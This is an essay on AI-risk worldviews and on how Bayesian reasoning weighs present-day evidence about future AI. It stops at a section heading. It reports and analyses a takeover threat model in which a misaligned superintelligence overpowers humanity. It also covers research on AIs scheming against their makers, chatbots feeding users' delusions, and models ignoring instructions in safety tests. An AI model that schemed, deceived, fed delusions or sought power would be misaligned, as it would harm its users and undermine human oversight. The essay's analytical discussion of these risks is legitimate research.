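# Can present-day evidence test views about the risks of future AI?

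## Three worldviews about AI risk and their claims about present and future systems

Researchers disagree sharply about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is. Some think advanced AI may well kill or permanently disempower humanity unless development changes course. Others think the main dangers are harms already happening, such as discrimination, exploitation and concentrated corporate power. Still others think catastrophe is very unlikely because they expect AI's capabilities to stall, its effects to spread slowly, or people to keep control without extraordinary effort.

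The dispute drew wide public attention in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. People on every side now cite the behavior of present-day AI as support for their position, although much of their disagreement is about systems that nobody has built.

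Each position is a worldview, meaning a bundle of factual claims, assumptions, ways of reading evidence and sometimes values. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the word this way in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and add that the parts of a bundle reinforce each other. The parts can be separated into claims about what today's systems are like, what future systems will be like, how today's systems will lead to future ones, and what deserves attention and money first. Evidence from 2026 bears directly only on claims about today's systems.

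### The catastrophic-risk view

The best-known statement of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and Soares is its president. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if any group uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI that outdoes every human at almost every mental task. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares do not fear any AI system that exists now.

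Their main claim about existing systems concerns how engineers produce them. Engineers arrange billions of numbers into a mathematical structure and let a fairly simple algorithm adjust the numbers as it processes trillions of words. Nobody can read the result the way a programmer reads ordinary code, which is why the book calls AIs "grown, not crafted." MIRI's online essay *The Problem* adds that further training changes a model's surface behavior without deeply instilling the goals its developers want.

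MIRI's argument from there to extinction has several steps. Companies want AI that can finish long and difficult projects, which requires pursuing an objective despite obstacles, so commercial demand favors goal-directed systems. Training will probably not give those systems the goals their developers intended. MIRI's analogy is evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but left them with a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until junk food existed. AI will also keep improving past the human level, since computers are faster than brains and far easier to enlarge. Finally, for a superintelligence with almost any goal, power and resources are useful and a human who might switch it off is an obstacle, which would lead to a conflict that humans would lose.

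MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% without an aggressive policy response soon. MIRI's priority is to stop AI development altogether until someone solves the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite present harms for what they reveal about how AIs work. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page of their book's online supplement, discusses chatbots that feed users' delusions. The two emphasize that the chatbots do this even though they seem to know better and their developers try hard to stop it. They expressly decline to argue that small harms now foretell larger ones later. MIRI also maintains that many of the alignment problems of a superintelligence do not appear in weaker, safer systems. Kraus finds that the book does not make clear why anyone should expect such a clean break between AIs weak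 enough to study and AIs too strong to stop.

### The ethics-focused view

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature on existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. They report that critics think people should worry instead about the monopoly power of large technology companies, society's dependence on infrastructure those companies own, and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. The critics they cite include the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who traced talk of human extinction from AI to a group of related futurist ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism.

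The review started from 233 search results and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers. Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers define AI by comparison with humans, or by inner states such as consciousness, and that few discuss corporate power or the physical infrastructure AI needs. This is a fair criticism of the literature but weaker evidence about AI, because an argument can be right even if 81 papers defend it poorly, and because, as the reviewers acknowledge, their search excluded the books and blogs that dominate the debate.

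A second text, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, is an essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues that responds to the 2023 statement. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, though other critics in this camp fear the power of such companies. The essay claims that governments today can use facial recognition to track people and limit basic freedoms, and that image generators can depict events that never happened.

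Their claim about the future is that extinction by a rogue AI is "extremely unlikely." They argue that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, hunting, or altering the environment, and that AI does none of these on its own because people supply its power, chips and networks. A superintelligence could do without humans only after mining, shipping, power generation and chip manufacture had all become fully automatic, and each advance toward that would be a "checkpoint" at which people could notice and intervene. They respond to the worry that an AI might manipulate people into helping it by saying that the place to start is the manipulation and misinformation AI already makes possible. That is a sensible place to start, but it does not show that a much more capable manipulator would fail.

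The essay's claims about the present do not depend on this forecast. Facial recognition threatens the people it tracks whether or not a superintelligence ever arrives, so a person could accept all of those claims and have no opinion on extinction. Most of the ethics-focused view's central factual claims are about the present, and ordinary research can test them.

Even this camp needs a view of the future to rank harms, though not to describe them. Richards and colleagues argue that laws, funding and attention are finite, that extinction is improbable, and that talk of it diverts effort from documented harms. Without the second premise, their case for putting documented harms first would be much weaker. They accept this when they say the checkpoints would show when the risk had become pressing enough to prioritize.

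### Two kinds of skeptic

Some skeptics doubt that AI will soon become capable enough to threaten humanity. They point out that models invent falsehoods and miss simple inferences, and they see no credible near-term route to superintelligence. Others grant rapid technical progress but doubt that it will have the effects people fear.

Narayanan and Kapoor belong with those who doubt the effects, though they are skeptics here only in the sense that they think catastrophe very unlikely. They reject the label "skeptic" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up to the 2025 essay, noting that the essay's second sentence compared AI to electricity. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, whose effects were large and took decades.

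Their evidence about present-day AI is about how it is used. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They also examined about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behavior to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most rely on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is safety. For example, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice, partly because it had learned to use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that would not exist when the prediction was needed.

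"AI as Normal Technology" argues that new methods must be turned into products, products must be adopted, and organizations must then change how they work, and that each of these stages takes time. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much out of electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings around production lines. The paper argues that this gradual process also protects against misaligned AI, because organizations will not hand consequential decisions to a system that has not proved itself on smaller ones. For example, they will stop using a robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly. The paper recommends policies that build society's capacity to absorb shocks, and it ranks inequality, job losses and concentrated power far above AI takeover as concerns.

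| Worldview | Present systems | Future systems | Path between them | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk | Developers grow AIs they cannot read or reliably steer | A superintelligence would pursue unintended goals and defeat humanity | Demand for goal-directed AI, unreliable training, no pause at human level | Halt development until someone solves alignment |
| Ethics-focused | AI already aids surveillance, discrimination and corporate power | Few commitments; some holders call extinction extremely unlikely | Today's institutions and incentives shape whatever comes | Documented harms first |
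| Skeptical, about capabilities | Models make basic errors | No superintelligence in the near term | Progress stalls, or comes slowly enough for safeguards to keep up | No emergency measures against extinction |
| Skeptical, about effects (normal-technology) | Use is shallow, and slow to spread where errors are costly | Powerful AI that people still control | Organizations change slowly and demand proof of reliability | Resilience; inequality and concentrated power before takeover |

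### What each camp could afford to lose

Some entries in the table matter more than others to the people who hold them. A core claim is one that people cannot give up without abandoning the worldview. An auxiliary assumption is an extra premise that helps derive a prediction from the core claims, and people can drop it while keeping the worldview if the prediction fails.

Timing is not central to Yudkowsky and Soares's view. They say superintelligence will come at some point but decline to say when, so a decade of slow AI progress would not refute them. Their view would be wrong if someone built a superintelligence with current methods and it turned out to be reliably docile.

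Narayanan and Kapoor's core causal claims are that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the system, where better engineering cannot remove them. They also made specific predictions, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. If that prediction failed, their case for slow economic change would still hold, but their case for easy control would be weaker, because it relies on the idea that AI will not be much more capable than people assisted by AI.

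Outsiders can disagree with a camp about which claims are central to its view. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He disputed six theses, including that AI will diffuse slowly and that control is sufficient without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had mistaken their cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their view of the larger dispute. Whether AI can rapidly improve itself is a crux for Alexander, but they had barely mentioned it because they think the bottlenecks lie elsewhere. They also describe their thesis as a very weak claim that strikes many readers as almost a tautology. That seems too modest, given that Yudkowsky and Soares deny it outright. Moving claims out of a camp's core also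 makes it harder for any event to count against its view, and critics of every camp have accused it of doing this.

### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to find out what kind of premise divides people on AI risk. They analyzed the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists and technologists, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently broke each guest's reasoning into conclusions and supporting premises, including unstated ones, and a third model compared and merged the results. An earlier working paper with the same title classified premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. The revision separates forecasts from claims about current facts and calls the moral type "evaluative."

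On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one and kept the pairs whose conclusions could not both be true. In those pairs they looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers agreed on everything else. Koçak and colleagues then compared each type of premise's share of the root disagreements with its share of all premises, to see which types conflict was concentrated in.

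| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests talked about current facts more than anything else, but disagreed about them much less than that would suggest. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled, both consider extinction unacceptable and broadly agree on what today's systems can do. They disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether anyone could recover from a failure.

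Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. This supports the extraction of arguments more than the later sorting of disagreements, which the models also did. A bigger limitation is that the study compared optimists with pessimists, whereas the ethics-focused and catastrophic-risk camps disagree largely about priorities. Its finding that values seldom divide people may therefore not apply to them. For the dispute over extinction itself, the result suggests that one more fact about a current model will not settle things, because the two sides already mostly agree about current models and the fact could change their views only through a causal claim that they do not share.

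The camps also overlap. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, accepts that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence but argues that the fundamental danger is the power it would confer and the dangerous technologies it would make more accessible, whether or not an AI ever escapes control. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of serious risks includes bias, surveillance and worsening labor conditions, which also concern ethics-focused critics. A person can think both that facial recognition does grave harm now and that superintelligence would be lethal later. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a mixture of their view and that of AI 2027 may be incoherent, but they also say that a reader can consistently accept their economic argument without their argument about safety. People can therefore accept some of a camp's claims without accepting the rest, and an event may bear on only some of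 those claims.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, disappointed many people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a surge of interest in their essay afterwards. They thought this strange because their view predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change how many people accept it. The disappointment gave more support to skeptics who doubt capabilities, though a single update to one product is weak evidence about where AI is heading. It did little to weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's position, since they decline to say when superintelligence will come. People can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how far to shift their beliefs only if they can say how strongly each view led them to expect the event.

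## How an observation favours one worldview over another

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change someone's confidence in a claim. Its simplest form uses odds, which compare the probabilities of two rival claims. Someone who thinks claim A is three times as probable as claim B has odds of 3 to 1 on A. The rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

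The prior odds are the odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. A claim's likelihood is the probability it gives to the observation, or how probable the observation would be if the claim were true. Dividing A's likelihood by B's gives the likelihood ratio. In symbols, with E for the observation and a vertical bar for "given":

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(E | A) / P(E | B))

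The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American deaths in the year 2000. About 57% of the people who died that year were 75 or older, compared with less than 6% of those who survived. Learning that a randomly chosen American was at least 75 therefore multiplies the odds that this person died that year by about ten. The probability of death still rises to only 8%, because it started below 1%.

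When people say that evidence supports a claim, they may mean that it made the claim more probable than before, or that the claim is now probable. Evidence about AI risk can do the first without doing the second. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe has a 1% chance would raise that to about 8% after seeing an event that is nine times as likely if the catastrophic-risk view is right as if it is wrong. That is a large change, but they would still think catastrophe will probably not happen.

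The rule is useful in a dispute because people can often agree on likelihoods when they cannot agree on priors. Two doctors may disagree about whether a patient has a rare disease and still agree about how often the disease produces a positive test. To judge that rate, they need to know something about the test as well as the disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that hypotheses in general usually give a probability to an observation only with the help of auxiliary assumptions. For example, the claim that a superintelligence would pursue unintended goals gives no probability to a chatbot flattering its users in 2026 unless someone adds an assumption about how today's systems resemble later ones.

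### Events that every camp expected

Suppose that a company's newest model ignores an explicit instruction during a test. Someone who holds the catastrophic-risk view might have given this a probability of 0.90, because they think training does not reliably instill the goals that developers want. Someone who holds the normal-technology view might have given it 0.85, because new technology is usually unreliable at first. (These numbers are only illustrations.) The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. A person who thought the two views equally likely would now give the catastrophic-risk view a probability of 51%. It would take about twelve independent observations like this one to double the odds.

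The same observation can greatly lower the probability of a view that made it seem unlikely. The table adds the ethics-focused view and a fourth, optimistic view, on which current training already makes models do what their developers intend. The example assumes that these four views are the only possibilities and starts each at 25%.

| View | Probability it gives to the incident | Belief if the incident happens | Belief if it does not |
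|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk | 0.90 | 33.3% | 7.7% |
| Ethics-focused | 0.85 | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| Normal-technology | 0.85 | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| Training already works | 0.10 | 3.7% | 69.2% |

If the incident happens, the first three views all become more probable, and all the probability they gain comes from the fourth. The incident is therefore informative, because anyone who had taken the fourth view seriously should then mostly give it up. Members of the other three camps could all correctly cite it as support, but it does little to settle the dispute between them.

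A view can also gain support from an event about which it is neutral, because the likelihood ratio depends on the rival view too. This may have happened when GPT-5's disappointing release drew interest to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Suppose a disappointing release had a probability of 0.5 on the normal-technology view and 0.2 on a view that AI is racing toward superintelligence. The disappointment would then favour the normal-technology view by 2.5 to 1. Some people who moved toward Narayanan and Kapoor may have misread them, but others may have been moving away from AI 2027, which is reasonable because the release fell short of what that scenario had led them to expect.

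### Gains and losses must balance

If an event would raise someone's confidence in a view, its failure to occur must lower that confidence. Suppose someone gives a view a prior probability of 0.20, and an event has a probability of 0.9 if the view is true and 0.6 if it is false. The overall probability of the event is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.66. Confidence in the view rises to 0.18 / 0.66, about 0.27, if the event happens, and falls to 0.02 / 0.34, about 0.06, if it does not. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly the prior of 0.20.

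Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and it follows from the ordinary laws of probability:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

If one of the two posterior probabilities is above the prior, the other must be below it. Yudkowsky's example of people breaking this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. A woman was judged guilty if she had led a bad life, but also if she had led a good one, because witches were thought to take care to seem virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison were taken as proof of guilt. Anyone who watched a single trial would have seen only one branch of this reasoning, which is why Yudkowsky recommends writing predictions down before the result is known.

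A worldview can gain more support from one outcome than it loses from the other. Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives an example from the war in Ukraine. One theory says that each new type of weapon the West sends has a 2% chance of provoking Russia to use a tactical nuclear weapon, and the other says the chance is zero. A nuclear strike would prove the first theory. But after three shipments without a strike, someone who began with even odds should still give that theory a 48.5% chance of being true. When a view gives an event a low probability, each time the event doesn't happen is only slight evidence against the view.

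The rule also limits how much people can expect to change their minds. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, argued that people who expect to be more worried once they see advanced AI up close should worry accordingly now. Joe Carlsmith, who was working for the funder Open Philanthropy, had noticed that each new model frightened people who had fully expected models to improve. In one of the essay's examples, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, which did not exist yet, will be "scary smart," and expects to put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. That person's estimate today has to be 42%, the weighted average of the two. Someone who says 10% today but expects to jump to 50% after seeing the model is inconsistent.

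Carlsmith had made a similar mistake. An earlier report of his put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. These figures implied that he would be about 92% confident of survival once such systems existed. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened than that.

Carlsmith also notes that, contrary to a common misreading, a rational person can sometimes predict the direction in which their views will move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make them surer. The average of their possible future confidence levels still equals their current confidence, because there is a 1% chance of a very large fall. In another example, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead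 and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill them. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so in one mile. Their risk of death is 8% now, and it will probably rise to 10% when no sign appears. In the same way, someone who thinks that human-level AI is likely but catastrophe is not can expect to become somewhat more worried as such AI gets closer. Growing worry among skeptics is therefore weak evidence that their earlier views were wrong.

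But there is a limit to how far the worry can predictably grow. Nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their probability for something will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will ever grow tenfold. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate that the risk is one in five million. Someone who accepts that estimate must be at least 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that would take them above 0.2%. The same limit applies to pessimists. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90% should allow at most a one-in-five chance that evidence will ever bring them down to 50%. If they think such evidence is more likely than that, their 90% is too high.

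These limits hold only for people who trust their later judgment. Carlsmith's exception is someone with a fear of flying, who knows that a crash will feel much more likely on board and has no reason to raise their estimate now. A skeptic could say the same about the alarm they expect to feel in front of an impressive machine. This is fair if they can explain why the alarm would be a mistake, but they would then have to discount the alarm when they feel it.

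Carlsmith thinks that some people who worry about AI apply a double standard to evidence. He recalls overhearing one of them say in 2018 that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. No assignment of probabilities allows this, because if some results of an experiment on AI models would raise someone's estimate of the danger, other possible results must lower it.

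One way to guard against this is to write down the possible changes beforehand. In *How will we update about scheming?*, a post on the blog of the safety group Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2025) described in numbers how he expected to change his mind about "scheming", meaning that AIs would secretly plot against the people who made them. He put a 25% chance on scheming in the first AIs able to replace top human experts. By the rule above, someone at 25% should allow at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 75%. Readers can compare expectations written in advance with what the author says later, which they cannot do if the author gives an opinion only after the news.

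### The cost of a flexible theory

The examples so far have given each view a single likelihood, but a worldview comes in many versions. Versions of the catastrophic-risk view differ, for example, on whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2060 and whether there are clear warnings first. The probability of an observation under the whole view, called the marginal likelihood, is the average of its probabilities under each version, weighted by how plausible each version was before the observation.

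Suppose a question has ten possible answers. A sharp theory gives one of them a probability of 0.8 and divides the remaining 0.2 equally among the other nine, or about 0.022 each. A vague theory gives every answer 0.1. If the answer with 0.8 is correct, the odds move eightfold towards the sharp theory. If any other answer is correct, they move about 4.5-fold against it. Someone who started with even odds would give the sharp theory a probability of 89% in the first case and 18% in the second.

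The vague theory's loss of support is easy to miss because one of its versions may fit the result perfectly. Suppose the vague theory consists of ten versions, each equally plausible beforehand and each giving a probability of 1 to a different answer. Whatever the result, one version will have predicted it with a probability of 1, which is higher than the sharp theory's 0.8. A supporter may point to that version after the event, but it had only a tenth of the vague theory's weight, so the theory as a whole gave the result a probability of 0.1. The result therefore favours the sharp theory by a factor of eight.

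*Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a post on the blog Error Statistics, quotes the statistician Richard Royall on an example in which someone turns over the top card of a shuffled deck and finds the ace of diamonds. This was certain if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds, and had a probability of 1 in 52 if the deck is normal. The card therefore favours the trick deck over the normal one by a factor of 52, and any other card would have favoured a different trick deck just as much. Royall accepted this, but replied that strong evidence for a hypothesis is not by itself a reason to believe it. The post rejects likelihood ratios as an account of evidence because of this result.

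Averaging over the possible trick decks removes most of the puzzle. There are 52 of them, each made up of copies of a single card. If nobody had reason to suspect one more than another, the probability of drawing the ace of diamonds from a trick deck was 1 in 52, the same as from a normal deck. Drawing it is therefore no evidence of trickery, and shows only which trick deck this would be if it were one. If someone had announced beforehand that the deck was all aces of diamonds, the draw would favour their claim over a normal deck by the full factor of 52.

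In the textbook chapter *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, MacKay (2003) uses the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 to show how large the effect can become. One theory is that each number is the previous one plus a fixed whole number. Another is that a cubic formula with three adjustable fractions turns each number into the next. Both fit perfectly, but the cubic formula that fits gives −19.9 and 1043.8 as the next two numbers, where most people would say 15 and 19.

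To compare them, MacKay lets the starting number and the fixed step each be any whole number from −50 to 50. Only one of the 101 × 101 combinations produces the sequence, so its probability under the first theory is about 1 in 10,000. The fractions in the cubic formula can take many more values, with numerators from −50 to 50 and denominators from 1 to 50. Only a tiny share of these combinations produces the sequence, so its probability under the cubic theory is about 2.5 in a trillion. MacKay gives the two theories equal priors and never penalizes complexity as such. The sequence still favours the simple rule by about forty million to one, because a far smaller share of the cubic theory's versions produces it.

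MacKay splits the marginal likelihood into two parts:

marginal likelihood ≈ best-fit likelihood × Occam factor

The best-fit likelihood is the probability that a theory's best-fitting version assigned to the data. The Occam factor, named after the principle of preferring simple explanations, is roughly the share of the theory's versions that remain plausible given the data. In the example with ten answers, the vague theory has a best-fit likelihood of 1 and an Occam factor of one tenth.

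The size of the penalty depends on the weights that people gave to the versions. MacKay concedes this, and says that no inference is possible without assumptions. If the vague theory's supporters had put half of their weight on the answer that turned out to be correct, they would have lost by a factor of only 1.6. But they would have had to choose those weights before seeing the result, and they would have lost more heavily if a different answer had been correct. Whether it matters in itself that someone devised a version only after the result is a separate question, about prediction and accommodation.

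It is sometimes right to be vague. If all ten answers are equally likely, a theory that predicts just one of them will be wrong nine times out of ten. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that nobody can date the arrival of superintelligence. But by not giving a date, they allow for both rapid and slow progress in any particular year, so rapid progress in that year supports their view only weakly. Someone who had predicted only rapid progress would deserve more credit.

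### Priors, missing numbers and missing theories

Bayes' rule does not determine the priors. Titelbaum (2024) explains that the content of a hypothesis can settle its likelihood, for example when the hypothesis entails the result of an experiment or gives it a definite chance, but not how plausible the hypothesis was to start with. Priors on AI risk are very far apart. If one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% and another puts it at one in five million, their odds differ by a factor of about 45 million. An event with a likelihood ratio of nine would move the first person to almost 99% and the second to about one in 560,000. Both would have updated correctly, but they would still disagree about nearly everything that matters for policy.

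Strong enough evidence can overcome a gap like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rough bounds on the priors are often enough, because a large likelihood ratio turns a wide range of priors into a narrow range of conclusions. If nobody thinks one theory is more than 1,000 times as plausible as its rival, then evidence that favors the rival by more than 100,000 to 1 will leave everyone giving the first theory a probability below 1%. Physicists and geneticists sometimes have evidence this strong. A contested test of a chatbot will not provide it, so priors will still matter a great deal in arguments about AI.

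The likelihoods are harder to settle because no camp has stated them in full. In Asterisk's 2025 article *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two sides jointly describe what each expects. The AI 2027 side expects continuous progress that speeds up sharply around the time AIs automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", expect gradual, year-on-year economic growth. Steady improvement before AI research is automated would therefore not separate the two sides very well, but the descriptions do not show whether the likelihood ratio would be 1.1 or 2.

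Ranges can partly make up for missing numbers. In the example of the model that ignored an instruction, the probability of the incident might be between 0.70 and 0.95 under the catastrophic-risk view and between 0.60 and 0.90 under the normal-technology view. The likelihood ratio could then be anywhere from 0.78 to 1.58, so we cannot tell which view the incident favours. If we instead compare the catastrophic-risk view with one that puts the probability between 0.05 and 0.20, the ratio is at least 3.5. A rough estimate can therefore show that an incident counts against a view that made it unlikely, even though it is much too rough to decide between two views that both made it likely.

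The rule also requires hypotheses that cannot both be true, and the camps' views do not always conflict in this way. A person can accept the main factual claims of both the ethics-focused and the catastrophic-risk views, so the odds between the two have no clear meaning until someone identifies claims on which they conflict. "Extinction from AI is extremely unlikely" and "extinction from AI is likely" are such a pair. The rule does not apply to priorities, because a judgment that documented harms deserve money first does not imply a probability for any observation. Evidence can change such a judgment only by changing a factual belief behind it.

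The table of four views assumed that one of them was right, but all four might be false, even if the numbers are good. Doctors face the same difficulty when a patient has a disease that nobody has identified yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the difficulty affects only conclusions in a theory's favour. If evidence makes a theory very improbable compared with its listed rivals, it stays very improbable when more rivals are added, since they can only lower its probability. But a theory that is more probable than every listed rival is not necessarily probable, because a theory that nobody has thought of may fit the evidence better.

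Adding "none of the above" to the list of theories rarely helps, because someone then has to say how probable the observation would be if every known theory were false, and there is almost never a way to work that out. For this reason, MacKay treats the list as permanently open and expects researchers to invent new theories when the old ones fail. Public debate about AI often considers too few theories. Nielsen's position, that the main danger is the power superintelligence would confer even if it never escaped control, is a real alternative to both easy control and AI takeover. An argument that refutes easy control therefore does not establish takeover unless Nielsen's position has also been ruled out.

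### Related incidents

Supporters of a worldview tend to cite many incidents rather than a single one. If the incidents are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so many pieces of weak evidence can add up to strong evidence. For example, ten incidents that each favor a view by 1.5 to 1 would together favor it by about 58 to 1.

Independence here has a technical meaning, which is that once a person assumes a particular view is true, learning about one incident does not change how much they expect the next. AI incidents often fail this condition. Suppose that a chatbot feeds one user's delusions. Whichever view is true, other users of the same chatbot are now likely to report the same thing, because they are talking to the same model. The second report then needs its own likelihood, calculated by someone who already knows about the first:

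P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H and E1)

If a chatbot's first report has a probability of 0.6 under one view and 0.4 under its rival, it favours the first view by 1.5 to 1. If a second report from the same chatbot has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93 once the first is known, it multiplies that ratio by only 1.02. Nine such reports after the first would bring the total to about 1.8 to 1, whereas treating all ten as independent, each with a factor of 1.5, would give about 58 to 1.

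The number of separate causes matters more than the number of reports. Ten newspaper articles about one incident count as one observation. Failures in models from several companies that use different training methods are closer to independent than repeated failures in one model, although companies that copy each other's methods can also copy each other's mistakes. Repeated harms are no less serious for the people who suffer them, but they are weaker evidence about which worldview is right than their number suggests.

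A model's results on similar tasks tend to go together. If a model does well on five programming tests, everyone should already largely expect it to do well on a sixth, so a sixth good result adds little to the case that AI will soon be able to do everything. Similarly, once a skeptic has collected several arithmetic mistakes from one model, another adds little to the skeptic's case.

### Incidents that someone went looking for

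How people find incidents also affects what the incidents show. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates this with a fishing example that originated with the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone catches fish from a lake with a net, and every fish caught is more than ten inches long. If the net could also catch shorter fish, this would favour the hypothesis that all the fish in the lake are that long over the hypothesis that only half of them are. But if the holes in the net are ten inches wide, it could not have caught a shorter fish, so both hypotheses give the observation the same probability and the likelihood ratio is 1.

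Researchers design tests to bring out AI misbehaviour, and a striking failure is easier to publish than a test in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose that a dangerous kind of model misbehaves in 5% of tests and a safe kind in 1%. If a researcher picks one test in advance and the model misbehaves in it, the result favours the dangerous kind by 5 to 1. Now suppose that researchers run 100 independent tests and the public learns only that at least one produced misbehaviour. This would happen 99% of the time with the dangerous kind and 63% with the safe kind, so the ratio drops to about 1.6 to 1. With 1,000 tests, both kinds are almost certain to misbehave at least once, so learning that a model did provides almost no evidence about which kind it is.

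A headline saying that an AI model misbehaved in a safety test could describe either one failure in 100 tests or five. Five failures favour the dangerous kind by about 62 to 1, while one failure favours the safe kind by about 12 to 1. A reader who knows only the headline should therefore change their view very little. A reader who also knows the number of failures and tests, and how the researchers chose the tests, may have good reason to change their view a lot in either direction.

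Deliberate searching is still worthwhile. A single example refutes the claim that a model never does something, however many attempts it took to find, and developers need to know about rare failures to fix them. Selecting examples this way becomes a problem when people use them to judge how common the behaviour is.

Every camp selects its evidence. People who fear catastrophe collect cases of deception, critics of the industry collect cases of discrimination, skeptics collect mistakes by models that their makers called brilliant, and companies advertise successes. Someone who reads only one of these collections will see many events that their view predicted, but might have seen the same events if the view were false. To correct for this, they would need to know what the collectors left out, such as tests in which nothing happened or hiring tools that an audit cleared. Without that information,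 a fair likelihood is the probability, under each worldview, that this collector would have found and published this case. For a determined collector, that probability is close to 1 under every worldview.

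## Whether findings about present systems apply to future ones

Even a complete record of AI tests, including every one in which nothing went wrong, would cover only existing models, while the catastrophic-risk view is about systems that nobody has built. Anyone who uses the record to judge that view relies on a transfer assumption, which is that observations of present systems are informative about those future ones. Few people think that all findings transfer or that none do, so it helps to work out how partial doubt about transfer affects the weight of a piece of evidence.

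### What doubt about transfer does to evidence

Suppose researchers find that a model keeps following its developers' instructions when they give it new powers. One view is that people will manage to control advanced AI, and its rival is that they will fail. If today's models resemble future ones in this respect, the first view gives the finding a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.2. If they do not, the finding reflects some peculiarity of current models, and both views give it 0.5. Let b be the probability that findings of this kind transfer. Each view's likelihood is then a weighted average:

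P(finding | view) = b × (likelihood if it transfers) + (1 − b) × 0.5

The likelihood ratio between the two views is therefore:

(0.8b + 0.5(1 − b)) / (0.2b + 0.5(1 − b))

| b | Likelihood ratio | Belief that control will work, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |

Better evidence of the same kind cannot make up for a low b, the probability that a finding about present models transfers to future ones. Suppose the finding would be decisive if it transferred, with likelihoods of 1 and 0. The likelihood ratio is then (1 + b) / (1 − b), which is 3 when b is 0.5 and only 1.22 when b is 0.1. More tests on the same models cannot raise the ratio above this limit, because they only make people surer of what today's models are like. Someone who thinks b is 0.1 would learn more from a study of whether findings carry over from one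 generation of models to the next, since that could change b.

### The case that almost nothing transfers

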